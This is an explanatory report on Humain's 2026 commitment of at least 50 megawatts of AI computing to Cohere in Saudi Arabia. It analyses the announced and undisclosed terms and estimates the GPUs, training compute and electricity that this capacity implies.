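# The 2026 agreement between Humain and Cohere on 50 megawatts of AI computing in Saudi Arabia

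## Who are Humain and Cohere, and why is computing measured in megawatts?

Humain is a Saudi state-backed artificial intelligence (AI) company, and Cohere is a Canadian developer of AI models. On 9 July 2026 they announced that Humain would set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere's next generation of models. The capacity is due to go live by the fourth quarter of 2027. The companies also plan to develop models together, some in Arabic and some for what they call sovereign use, according to their press release, as reported in *HUMAIN pacts with Cohere to develop AI compute, sovereign models* (Gad, 2026).

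Computing capacity, or "compute", is the processing power needed to build and run AI models. Capacity is "dedicated" when only one customer can use it. The agreement is roughly one between a landlord and a tenant. Humain builds data centres, which are large buildings that house thousands of computers, and Cohere wants to use part of one. But Humain also makes models and sells software to businesses, as Cohere does.

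### Humain

The Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, launched Humain on 12 May 2025. PIF's *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025) names Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who also chairs PIF, as Humain's chairman. PIF wanted a single company to operate across the whole AI business. Humain was to streamline "various data center initiatives", buy hardware, and both invest and work in AI. Tareq Amin is Humain's chief executive.

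Humain has four lines of business: data centres, cloud services (computing that customers rent over a network), AI models and applications. Its main model is ALLaM, a large language model (software that reads and writes text) whose main language is Arabic. Humain inherited it from the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government agency that built the model and launched it in 2023, according to Middle East AI News' *HUMAIN, Cohere to build Arabic AI models*. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists among the applications a chatbot called Humain Chat, a range of computers called Horizon, and a product called Humain One. Humain has also bought a stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, according to Hemmadi's *Cohere lands compute and development deal with Saudi Arabia's AI firm Humain* (2026).

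The data centres matter most to the Cohere deal, and they are also the Saudi government's largest bet. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, keeps a database of national AI policies. Its entry on the company, *HumAIn* (2026), reports that PIF has allocated more than $40 billion to AI ventures, including Humain, with a focus on energy, data centres, chips and connectivity. A national contact point supplied the entry, so it is close to being the government's own description of its plans, and the sum is better read as a statement of intent than as money that Humain has received.

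PIF owned Humain when the company signed with Cohere in July 2026. PIF (2025) had announced the previous October that Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, would take a significant minority stake. The purchase closed in autumn 2026, and Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026) reported it on 1 November. PIF now holds 51% and Aramco 49%. Aramco's cash contributions during 2026 total about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion), according to the release reproduced in Abdel Azim's *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (2026). Aramco is also contributing its own AI, computing and digital assets. The cash goes to Humain, which can spend it on construction.

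The change of ownership matters less to Cohere than the percentages suggest, because the Saudi state still controls Humain, now through two shareholders instead of one. One practical difference is that Aramco, Humain's second-largest owner, also expects to be a customer, running AI for its industrial operations on Humain's infrastructure. Private shareholders may come later. *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026) reports that Amin has said he wants to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029, and that state capital largely paid for the company's growth up to September.

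### Cohere

Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded Cohere in 2019, and the company is based in Toronto. Gomez, the chief executive, had worked at Google's AI research division, Google Brain. He co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's large language models. Quartz's *What is Cohere* lists document search, automated customer support and data summarisation as typical uses of Cohere's products.

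Cohere's main products are foundation models, large models that a developer trains on a broad range of data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. During training, the developer's software gives the model a stretch of text, has it predict the next word, measures the error, and slightly adjusts the model's internal values, called weights, to reduce it. The software repeats this over an enormous quantity of text, on thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference comes after training, when a computer runs a user's request through the model to produce an answer without changing the weights. Unlike a training run, inference continues for as long as people use the model, and its cost rises with use. Domain adaptation is a step between the two, in which someone trains a finished model a little further on the material of one language, industry or organisation, such as a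 bank's contracts.

Cohere competes with OpenAI and Anthropic for business customers and has made government contracts a focus, according to Semafor's *Saudi AI champion HUMAIN to supply compute to Canada startup Cohere* (2026). The Government of Canada's *Canada partners with Cohere to accelerate world-leading artificial intelligence* (2025) lists the Royal Bank of Canada, Bell, Oracle, Fujitsu and SAP among Cohere's partners, and Hemmadi names the Saudi telecoms group STC as a client. Cohere's products include Command for generating text, Embed and Rerank for searching a company's documents, Transcribe for speech, and a workplace platform called North. In September 2026, Cohere signed an agreement to merge with the German developer Aleph Alpha.

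Cohere's selling point is that customers can choose where its software runs. In the arrangement described in its *Private Deployment Overview*, the customer buys its own servers and chips, checks that they meet the requirements, and installs packaged software that contains the models, the program that handles requests and the tools for further training. The customer can then cut the system off from outside networks altogether. The software can also run in a virtual private cloud, a walled-off portion of a cloud provider's machines, though Cohere's documentation describes the protection there as somewhat less rigorous. In either case, according to Cohere's (2025) safety framework, the company has no access to the customer's data or computing environment. Customers who do not want to run the system themselves can choose Model Vault, listed in Cohere's *Deployment options*, which the company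 manages for them on isolated machines.

In a mass-market chatbot business, by contrast, members of the public type into an app and pay by subscription or not at all, while the developer runs the model, stores the conversations and bears the cost of every answer. Humain launched a product of this kind, Humain Chat, which runs on ALLaM and is available as an app for phones and the web (HUMAIN, 2025). Gomez has built his sales argument on the contrast. In McKinsey's *An AI platform tailored for the enterprise*, he warned that employees who paste sensitive documents into consumer services expose them, because the provider will train its models on that data. Gomez has a commercial interest in this warning, and it does not apply to every service. Whether a provider trains on what users type depends on its terms, and Cohere's larger rivals sell business editions that rule it out by default. Still,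 a ministry or a bank that runs the model on its own isolated machines does not have to rely on anyone's terms.

The difference also affects how much compute Cohere needs. A customer who installs Command on its own servers supplies the machines for inference, so Cohere, unlike a chatbot company, can gain such customers without adding much capacity. Cohere still has to find the machines to train each new model, and managed services such as Model Vault leave some of the inference to Cohere.

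### What "sovereign AI" means

Broadly, sovereign AI is AI that a country or organisation can run and govern under its own control. Everyone involved uses the phrase, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

Canadian ministers spoke of sovereignty in August 2025 when they signed a memorandum with Cohere, and much of the appeal for them was that the supplier is Canadian. When Cohere offers customers "complete data sovereignty", it means that the model and the data sit on machines the customer controls, whatever the supplier's nationality. Humain calls its data centres sovereign facilities, and when it launched its chatbot it also used the word for a model built in the kingdom and fluent in local language and culture. The French developer Mistral AI, which has its own agreement with Humain, uses the term "operational sovereignty" in *Mistral x HUMAIN* and ties it to open models that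 customers can modify.

These meanings can conflict. If Cohere helped build a model and a Saudi ministry ran it in a Riyadh data centre, the model would be sovereign by Cohere's usual definition. It would be at best half sovereign by the definition that made Cohere attractive to Ottawa, which requires a home-grown supplier. When the phrase appears in a press release, it can therefore be unclear who controls the building, the data, the model's weights or the company that made them.

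### Why the unit is the megawatt

Amin, who sells compute, said in July that the future of AI "will be defined by access to compute", according to Fast Company Middle East's *Humain and Cohere partner to build one of the Middle East's largest*. The obvious way to measure compute would be to count chips. Most large models train and run on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once. Engineers first designed them to draw images for video games, and AI models need much the same arithmetic. Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in AI data centres.

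The industry measures computing by electricity instead. A megawatt is a million watts, and a data centre's size in megawatts is the power it can draw. One reason for using this measure is that chips change much faster than buildings. Nvidia now releases a new generation roughly every year, while a large site takes longer than that to build. Meta expects to spend two to three years on its one-gigawatt (1,000-megawatt) data centre in Alberta, according to *Canada's Gulf investment ties deepen with Humain AI collaboration* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The grid connection, transformers and cooling plant limit how much power the site can use when it opens. The operator can replace the computers several times within that limit, but raising it requires new construction and often a long wait for the grid operator. A contract for megawatts leaves the choice of chip open, whereas a contract for a fixed number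 of one model, signed in mid-2026 for delivery in late 2027, could leave the customer with old equipment on the first day.

The other reason is that electricity is scarce in many places. In much of North America and Europe, a developer with money and chips on order can still wait years for enough power, so the power supply limits how much computing a site can hold. Saudi Arabia's pitch to foreign AI companies starts from this shortage, and the OECD entry cites abundant oil and growing renewable generation as the kingdom's advantage. The megawatt is therefore a less natural unit in Saudi Arabia than in Virginia or Ontario, because the kingdom has power but needs US permission to get the advanced American chips that would use it. That permission is an export licence, which the US Commerce Department grants for shipping controlled goods to a given country or buyer. Mohammed Soliman of the advisory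 firm McLarty Associates told Hancock in September that Saudi Arabia did not yet have the trade status under which the Emirati company G42 can buy such chips without a licence.

Humain's other agreements are also measured in megawatts but cover different kinds of equipment. The law firm Covington (2025), which advised the American chip designer Qualcomm, described a plan for 200 megawatts of Qualcomm equipment for inference. A news report on LexisNexis describes a first 100 megawatts with the MI450, an AI chip from Nvidia's rival AMD. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reported 84 megawatts with Nvidia, 50 of them for an American customer whom Humain did not name. Adding these figures together would not give a total quantity of computing, because the equipment differs in what it can do. For example, a developer could not sensibly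 train a large foundation model on any number of megawatts of racks designed for inference.

How much computing a site can do depends on its total power, the share of that power that reaches the computers, the calculations each chip performs per unit of electricity, and the share of the time the chips are busy. Suppose two sites each use 100 megawatts and their chips are equally busy. At the older site, 70 megawatts reach the computers and the rest goes to cooling and other overhead. At the newer site, 85 megawatts reach the computers, and the chips do three times as much work for the same electricity. The newer site then does about 3.6 times as much computing as the older one (85 × 3 ÷ 70), although a press release could describe both as 100 megawatts.

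The power that reaches the computers is called IT power, and announcements often leave unclear whether they mean that or the power used by the whole site. The difference can be large in a hot country, where cooling takes more electricity. Humain's targets are hard to compare for this reason. In September 2026 Hancock gave its goal for 2030 as 1.9 gigawatts of "AI computing capacity". Two months later, the release on the Aramco purchase gave a goal of 3 gigawatts of "AI data centre capacity" by the same year. Humain may have raised its target in between, or the second figure may include cooling.

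## What did the two companies announce, and what did they leave out?

In July, Humain and Cohere did not say either whether the 50 megawatts of "AI compute capacity" meant IT power or the draw of a whole site. The release does not seem to be on either company's website, and the fullest account of it is Gad's, from the day of the announcement. Fitzgerald, citing a joint statement, and Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute* give the central sentence in nearly the same words, so that wording is almost certainly the companies' own. Gad probably did not reproduce the whole text. Telecompaper's *Cohere teams up with Humain to deliver sovereign AI in Middle East* follows the release closely and includes a phrase about diplomatic alignment between Canada and Saudi Arabia that is missing from Gad's version.

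### The terms

The companies announced that Humain will dedicate at least 50 MW of AI computing capacity to Cohere's next foundation models. They said the deployment could expand over the following five years as demand for compute increases, and they expect it to be live by the fourth quarter of 2027.

According to Gad, the joint models include sovereign models (among them Arabic-language and domain-adapted foundation models) and special-purpose models for particular businesses and sectors. The companies did not give the number of models, their sizes or their release dates. Gad doesn't name the sectors, but MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi AI Firm HUMAIN Taps Cohere for Major Sovereign and Arabic LLM* mentions finance, healthcare and energy.

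The rest of the announcement concerns sales. Humain and Cohere will promote AI to organisations "across the region" for productivity, knowledge management, customer engagement and operational efficiency. Cohere brings its experience with secure business software, and Humain brings the data centres and everything that runs on them. The companies did not explain whose product a customer would buy, who would sign the contract or how the two would divide the revenue. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Humain, Cohere Launch Strategic Partnership to Expand AI Infrastructure in Saudi Arabia* describes this sales work as covering only Saudi Arabia.

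### What the capacity is for

Middle East AI News lists the intended uses of the computing capacity as model research and development, reinforcement learning, inference optimisation and future research. It names both companies as its source and discloses that it writes with AI assistance.

Reinforcement learning is training that usually comes after the next-word prediction stage. The model attempts many tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt, and the training software adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference optimisation reduces the computing a finished model needs to produce answers, for example by storing its weights at lower numerical precision. A developer does all of this work for itself, before or while serving customers.

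Hemmadi, writing in the Canadian business publication The Logic, described the purpose differently, saying Humain is committing the capacity "to host and run" Cohere's models and tools, which would make it mainly a place for inference. A hosting service has to run continuously, while a research cluster can be thousands of kilometres from any user and stop for a day without customers noticing. If Cohere uses the Saudi machines for research, they will hold its unfinished models and training data, and if it also serves customers from them, they will handle those customers' documents and other data.

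The research description has better support. The companies tied the capacity to "next-generation foundation models", and Amin spoke of supporting "the next generation of model research and development". In his short briefing, Hemmadi observes that a developer's demand for compute usually reflects current or expected use of its tools, which may explain how he described the deal. But Gomez's phrase, "our long-term compute requirements", is broad enough to include hosting. Many of the GPUs that train a model can also run it, and the published terms do not restrict Cohere to research. Most likely, Cohere will use the machines mainly for training and research, and will be free to serve customers from them if demand in the Gulf justifies it.

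### What each chief executive said

Amin presented the deal as an endorsement. He said Cohere's choice of Humain for its "first significant international AI compute deployment outside North America" showed the strength of the infrastructure that Humain is building. By his account, Humain gains a well-known model developer that it can name to other customers, but he did not mention revenue.

Gomez said Humain would give Cohere the "scale and flexibility" it needs for future generations of AI models for businesses. He said the two companies would also work on sovereign models that "will greatly benefit Saudi Arabia and beyond". Fast Company Middle East reported the second remark as a plan for models designed for Saudi Arabia and other international markets, which is more definite than his quoted words.

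Hemmadi accurately describes the agreement as the first compute deal outside North America that Cohere has announced. Asharq Al-Awsat called it Cohere's first international expansion outside North America, but Hemmadi points out that Cohere had already developed models with Fujitsu in Japan and LG CNS in South Korea.

### What "designate" commits anyone to

To designate something is to mark it for a purpose. A landlord who designates a floor of a new building for a tenant tells the public who he expects to move in, but not whether the tenant has signed a lease, what the rent is, or what happens if the building is finished late.

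Humain has used both firmer and weaker language about other customers. In November 2025, Amin said that Humain had contracted to supply the video-generation company Luma AI with the computing capacity of a 100-megawatt project, according to Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025). In September 2026, Humain agreed to host the models of another developer, Reflection AI, but "compute offtake", a customer's commitment to take capacity, was still "under exploration", according to The Datatech Times' *HUMAIN and Reflection AI partner on Saudi sovereign deployment* (2026). The Cohere wording falls between the two, going further than exploratory talks without stating that the parties have a supply contract. Gad's account of the release uses "collaboration" and "partnership" throughout and never "contract". Humain and Cohere may well have signed a binding contract in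 private, but nothing they published establishes that they did.

The companies announced that Humain will set aside "at least 50 MW" for Cohere, but not how much of that capacity Cohere must buy. Contracts for reserved capacity often require the customer to pay whether or not it uses the machines, which is known as take-or-pay, but the announcement leaves open whether this one does. If Cohere needed only 30 megawatts in 2028, it would still owe Humain for 50 under take-or-pay. Without such a clause, Humain would have 20 megawatts of expensive equipment earning nothing until it found another customer.

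Humain and Cohere announced an "ability to scale" over five years if demand grows. They did not say how much capacity could be added, how it would be priced, or whether Cohere has a contractual right to it. Humain may simply be willing to discuss expansion. Counted from the announcement, the five years end in July 2031, less than four years after the first machines are due to start. This period should not be taken for the length of the contract, which neither company has given.

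The fourth quarter of 2027 is a target date. The companies "expected" the capacity to be live "by" then, which could mean before 1 October or before the end of December. They also attached the date to the "expansion" of capacity without specifying how much of the 50 megawatts has to be running. Humain could switch on a first block of 10 megawatts in December 2027 and reasonably describe the deployment as live. Humain's releases often carry a disclaimer for such dates. One from May 2026, distributed by the Australian news agency AAP, includes a notice that it may contain forward-looking statements based on current expectations, and Mistral AI's announcement of its collaboration with Humain has a similar notice. Gad's account of the Cohere release does not include one, but the word "expected" also marks the date as a forecast.

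Press reports altered these terms slightly, and usually made them firmer.

| Report | What Humain does | Later growth | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gad, from the release | "will designate" | "ability to scale" | "expected to be live by" Q4 2027 |
| Asharq Al-Awsat | "will allocate" | "may be expanded" | "scheduled" for Q4 2027 |
| Fast Company Middle East | "will dedicate" | "expected to be added" | "expected to become operational by" Q4 2027 |
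| Semafor | "will supply" | no mention | "starting in late 2027" |
| Hemmadi | "is committing" | no mention | no mention |

Some of the variation in the verbs may come from translation. The Arabic report in Al-Eqtisadiah, *هيوماين" السعودية و"كوهير" الكندية تتعاونان لبناء بنية تحتية للذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), uses a verb that a translator could render as "allocate", "designate" or "dedicate". The differences over growth are harder to explain that way. Only Fast Company Middle East reported that the partners expect to add capacity, which is a stronger claim than saying that they can.

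The Circuit's *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere to build AI data center* (2026) makes a larger change, saying that the two companies are building a computing centre together. Arab News' *Saudi Arabia’s Humain, Canada’s Cohere join forces on AI infrastructure* (2026) likewise describes a partnership to build "one of the region's largest dedicated AI infrastructure deployments". In Gad's account, Humain provides the infrastructure and Cohere uses it, with no mention of Cohere paying for construction or owning any part of a building. The claim about size comes from the companies and is imprecise, since the project that Amin said he had contracted to Luma AI is twice as large.

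### What they did not disclose

Hemmadi confirms that the companies withheld the financial terms. They also left out most of the other details that an outsider would need to judge the deal:

- The price, and whether Cohere pays in cash, in some other form such as a share of model revenue, or partly by contributing its technology.
- Who buys the chips. These usually cost more than the building around them, so this decides which company bears most of the risk if the equipment loses value quickly.
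- The length of the contract and the conditions under which either side can leave it.
- The site. The companies announced the deal in Riyadh and Jeddah, but they did not say where the machines will be or whether the building exists yet.
- The type and number of chips.
- Who will own the models that the two build together. Middle East AI News reports that each company will contribute technology, expertise and intellectual property, which describes what goes into the models and leaves open who owns the result.
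- Any penalty if Humain delivers late, or delivers less than 50 megawatts.

The companies also did not say whether the agreement was exclusive. Humain, at least, seems to have remained free to work with other model developers. A month after the Cohere announcement, it agreed to work with Mistral AI, a direct competitor of Cohere, on much the same combination of infrastructure and models.

Companies often keep such terms private, but Cohere has dealt more openly with another supplier. In October 2026 the cloud company Boost Run won a five-year, $525.6 million contract to provide Cohere with dedicated GPUs, according to Compute Forecast's *Boost Run Lands $525.6 Million Cohere AI Cloud Deal*. That is exactly $12,000 an hour over five years of 365 days, a round number that suggests the parties multiplied a quantity of chips by an hourly rate. An outsider can use the price and term to estimate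 Cohere's annual spending on the contract (about $105 million) and compare it with the company's income, but can't do the same from the Humain announcement.

When Humain expanded its partnership with Nvidia in October, it gave no contract value, but it estimated that it would install about 27,000 GPUs and named their generations, according to EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026). The Cohere announcement did not specify a chip, perhaps because the companies had not yet chosen one in July, which would be sensible for machines due more than a year later. The choice may also have depended on what Humain could obtain.

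### Since July

Neither company appears to have made any further public statement about the agreement by early December 2026. They have announced no site, chip order, construction milestone or first joint model, and there is no sign that either has changed or cancelled the plan. Both have made other announcements since the agreement, so they have had chances to give an update. But the target date is about a year away, and suppliers often say little between signing a customer and switching on the machines, so the lack of news is weak evidence either way.

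The October expansion with Nvidia includes a separate commitment of 50 megawatts to a customer that The National describes only as American. The two commitments are easy to confuse because the figure matches Cohere's minimum, but Cohere is Canadian, and Humain had no obvious reason to conceal its name in October after announcing it three months earlier. Progress on the American customer's 50 megawatts would therefore not show that Humain is any closer to delivering Cohere's.

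## How much computing is 50 megawatts?

Fifty megawatts would probably run about 16,000 of the AI chips that Humain is now ordering. Humain and Cohere gave no chip count, so this estimate is based on other projects. The number could be about 6,500 higher if the companies meant IT power rather than the power drawn by the whole site.

### From megawatts to chips

The simplest estimate uses Humain's own figures. In October 2026 the company estimated that an 84 MW expansion with Nvidia would have about 27,000 GPUs, which works out to 3.1 kilowatts (kW) per GPU. At that rate, 50 MW is enough for about 16,000 GPUs.

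The 3.1 kW is an average over two generations of chip. EconoTimes, citing The National, reports that Humain allows 14 MW for about 6,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 70 MW for roughly 21,000 GPUs of the next generation, Vera Rubin. That is about 2.3 kW per Blackwell Ultra GPU and 3.3 kW per Vera Rubin GPU. At those rates, Cohere's 50 MW would power about 21,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs or 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs.

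SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, rates a Blackwell Ultra GPU at 1.4 kW alone and about 2.1 kW with its share of the host processor, network cards and cooling. Dividing 50 MW by 1.4 kW gives nearly 36,000 GPUs, but leaves no power for host processors, networking or cooling.

Another way to estimate the number of GPUs is to start from the rack, the cabinet in which Nvidia sells these chips 72 at a time. Nvidia budgets 136 kW for a Vera Rubin rack, or 1.9 kW per GPU. The building needs additional power, mostly for cooling. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates a site's peak draw by multiplying its IT power by about 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. The higher factor seems safer for a Saudi summer. At 1.4, each GPU needs 2.6 kW, so 50 MW would power about 19,000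 Vera Rubin GPUs, compared with 15,000 by Humain's ratio for the same chip.

The rack method gives a higher answer because it leaves equipment out. A large cluster also needs network switches, storage and management computers, many of them in racks of their own, and operators keep some power in reserve for failures. For example, Nvidia budgets 125 kW for one rack of an older system, the GB200, but its *DGX SuperPOD Architecture* calls for 1.2 MW for a block of eight, or 150 kW per rack.

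Nvidia also publishes a design for a complete 100 MW site with 40,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, which works out to 20,000 for 50 MW. But the design relies on software that shifts unused power from one rack to another, which Nvidia projects will fit up to 40% more GPUs into the same supply. Without the software, 50 MW would hold a little over 14,000. Nvidia also says a site used mostly for training may have to start with fewer racks, because training keeps each rack closer to its power limit. Cohere will probably use the machines mainly for training, so 14,000 to 16,000 GPUs is more realistic than 20,000.

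### Whole-site power or IT power

Humain's October figures most likely count the power of the whole site. Its 3.3 kW per Vera Rubin GPU is close to the 3.5 kW in Nvidia's whole-site design without the power-sharing software. Its 2.3 kW per Blackwell Ultra GPU is about a third more than the 1.75 kW in Nvidia's reference design for racks of that chip, and cooling and supporting equipment would add about that much. Humain may have counted differently with Cohere in July.

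If the 50 MW is IT power, the site as a whole would draw perhaps 60 to 70 MW, and every estimate rises.

| Basis of the estimate | GPUs if 50 MW is the whole site | GPUs if 50 MW is IT power |
|---|---|---|
| Humain's October average | 16,000 | 22,500 |
| Nvidia's Vera Rubin rack plus overhead | 19,000 | 26,500 |
| Nvidia's whole-site design with power sharing | 20,000 | 25,000 |

The top two rows use Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. The bottom row uses Nvidia's power budget, which allots 20 of every 100 MW to the building. The choice of definition changes the result by 25% to 40%, more than the choice between the two Nvidia methods does. The calculations below start from 16,000.

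### What the chips could train

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = GPUs × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can do per second under ideal conditions. For a Blackwell Ultra GPU working with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, it is 2.5 × 10¹⁵ (2.5 million billion). Nvidia lists 360 × 10¹⁵ for a rack of 72, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip, but that figure applies only when the chip can skip half of the multiplications because they involve zeros, which it can't do in ordinary training. SemiAnalysis's rating without this shortcut is 5 × 10¹⁵ for 8-bit numbers, which the chip handles twice as fast as 16-bit numbers, so its rating also implies 2.5 × 10¹⁵ for 16-bit numbers.

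Utilisation is the share of peak speed that a real run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, and 40% is a reasonable assumption for a well-run cluster. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds. The result is:

16,000 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations

A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes six operations per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. By that rule, 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would train a model with 400 billion weights on 50 trillion tokens.

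The assumption about the chip affects the estimate more than the others do. Blackwell Ultra is already on sale, and a data centre that opens at the end of 2027 would more likely contain Vera Rubin or something later. Nvidia rates a Vera Rubin GPU at 4 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. Running 15,000 of them for the same 90 days would yield 1.9 × 10²⁶ operations.

With 8-bit numbers, a Vera Rubin GPU's peak is 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the total rises to about 8 × 10²⁶ operations. Shorter numbers are faster to multiply but less exact, so a developer has to keep rounding errors from spoiling the run. The chips are also harder to keep busy, because the network does not speed up along with the arithmetic. The 8 × 10²⁶ figure is still based on 40% utilisation, so it is close to a ceiling for a run of that length.

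Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of many well-known models. The table uses those estimates to show how long Cohere's 50 MW would take to do the same amount of arithmetic.

| Model | Operations, by Epoch AI's estimate | Days with 16,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, 16-bit | Days with 15,000 Vera Rubin GPUs, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco Metabrain | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 15 | 2 |
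| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 109 | 17 |
| Grok-3 (xAI) | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 333 | 51 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10²⁶ | 362 | 55 |

Epoch AI labels its estimate for Claude Opus 4 "speculative" and its estimate for Grok-3 "high-precision". Cohere could match the training compute of Metabrain in little more than a week. Metabrain is the model of Saudi Aramco, now Humain's second-largest owner.

Epoch AI calculates that training for longer than about nine months is uneconomic, so a year-long run is not realistic. Nine months on the 16,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs would give 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations, still fewer than were used to train Grok-3.

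All the models in the table date from 2025 or earlier. The developers of the leading models of late 2026 have not published the figures needed for a comparable estimate. Epoch AI does, however, count the models above 10²⁶ operations. The first in its data was Grok-3, released in February 2025, and Epoch AI extrapolates to around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If Cohere finished a model of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in 2028, dozens of others would already have passed that mark.

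### Why one site cannot do everything at once

The 90-day example gives every chip to a single run, which no developer does for long. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* quotes Josh You of Epoch AI, who said the big companies are "throwing a lot of total compute at experiments" to find out which training recipes work. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, explained that a developer wants to know the method is right before it commits to a long and costly run. Cohere would have the same reason to keep some of its GPUs for experiments.

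Next-word training, reinforcement learning and serving users also make different demands on a cluster. In next-word training, each chip processes its own batch of text, and then all the chips exchange their corrections to the weights before starting the next batch. If Cohere takes away half of the chips, the run goes at roughly half the speed.

Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes to generating the model's attempts at tasks. The attempts do not depend on one another, so they can run on scattered groups of chips, but a long task can occupy a group for hours.

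User demand follows the working day. The operator needs enough chips for the busiest hour, so part of that capacity is mostly idle at night.

If Cohere gave 8,000 of its 16,000 GPUs to next-word training, 4,000 to reinforcement learning and experiments, and 4,000 to customers, a 90-day training run on the 8,000 would use about 6 × 10²⁵ operations. That is close to Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025. Reaching 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, as the whole cluster would in 90 days, would take six months. Cohere could instead use the whole cluster for next-word training for three months and then for reinforcement learning, but it would still need GPUs to serve customers during that time. It would need fewer of them because it often installs models on customers' own servers, which handle much of the serving.

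### Electricity

Drawing 50 MW at full load for a year would use 438 gigawatt-hours (50 MW × 8,760 hours). The 90-day training run would account for at most 108 gigawatt-hours of that. If the 50 MW covers only the IT equipment, a cooling factor of 1.4 would raise the yearly total to 613 gigawatt-hours. That is an upper limit, because the factor applies to the site's peak and cooling takes less power in cooler weather.

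At full power, the Cohere machines would use about a sixteenth as much electricity as San Diego, which draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI. They would not run at full power all year. In its budget for a 100 MW site, Nvidia assumes that 10 MW goes unused for AI work because of failures, restarts and pauses to save a copy of the model.

### Next to other sites

The two largest AI data centres in the world are now about 20 times the size of Cohere's share. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated the IT power of Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW, and that of Colossus 2, built in Tennessee by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, at 946 MW. Colossus 2 is 19 times the size of Cohere's share if the 50 MW is all IT power, and 26 times if the 50 MW covers the whole site, because only about 36 MW would then reach the computers. Epoch AI expects about four in five of its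 power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

The Saudi capacity is more than three times that of the 14 MW site Cohere has secured in British Columbia, and well above what Cohere gets from Boost Run under an October contract costing $12,000 an hour. SemiAnalysis puts the cost of a Blackwell Ultra GPU at $5.00 an hour retail and $2.31 an hour for a very large owner. At those rates, $12,000 an hour would cover 2,400 to 5,200 GPUs, compared with roughly 16,000 in Saudi Arabia. Boost Run may be supplying a different chip, so this is only an order-of-magnitude comparison.

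Governments and chip makers have announced national projects of similar size. In 2025, Nvidia described the first phase of Humain's own programme as a supercomputer with 18,000 Blackwell Ultra GPUs. In Japan, Nvidia is working on a government-backed site with 27,500 Vera Rubin GPUs, nearly twice as many as 50 MW would power.

### How the share shrinks by the end of 2027

Because chips keep changing, Epoch AI also ranks data centres by computing capacity, measured as the number of Nvidia H100s (a GPU from 2022) with the same peak speed on 8-bit numbers. A Blackwell Ultra GPU counts as about 2.5 H100s and a Vera Rubin GPU as nearly 9. Cohere's 50 MW would provide the capacity of about 54,000 H100s with Blackwell Ultra GPUs and 133,000 with Vera Rubin GPUs.

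In September 2024 the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 1, had computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s. Cohere's share of a Saudi site could exceed that when the site opens. But the computing power of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled about every seven months since September 2024. Epoch AI estimated that Colossus 2 had the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s in July 2026, and expects a site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 3.5 million in November 2027, when the Cohere capacity is due.

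If Humain had switched on 50 MW of Blackwell Ultra GPUs on the day of the announcement, Cohere would have had about 5% of the computing capacity of the largest site. In November 2027, the same chips would amount to 1.5% of the largest site's capacity, while 50 MW of Vera Rubin GPUs would amount to just under 4%. The Iowa site's expected date is uncertain, and Epoch AI says that delays are more likely than early openings.

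The computing power of the AI chips sold across the industry each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. At that rate, it would grow about fourfold in the year and a half from the announcement to the end of 2027, and a fixed number of chips would fall to a quarter of its original share of new supply. Because the companies agreed on megawatts, Humain can use newer chips. Based on Humain's power figures, Vera Rubin does about 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt as Blackwell Ultra. With that improvement, Cohere's share of new supply would fall by about 40% instead of 75%.

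### "Frontier" and "one of the region's largest"

Cohere's 50 MW is too small to fit Arab News's description of infrastructure that would power "the next generation of frontier AI models", since "frontier" usually means the most capable models of the moment. When Epoch AI launched its database of data centres in 2025, it projected that the largest training run two years later could use the equivalent of 2.5 million H100s if the trend held. Cohere's 50 MW, filled with Vera Rubin GPUs and devoted entirely to one training run, would provide about 5% of that. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the five largest frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI), which do not include Cohere.

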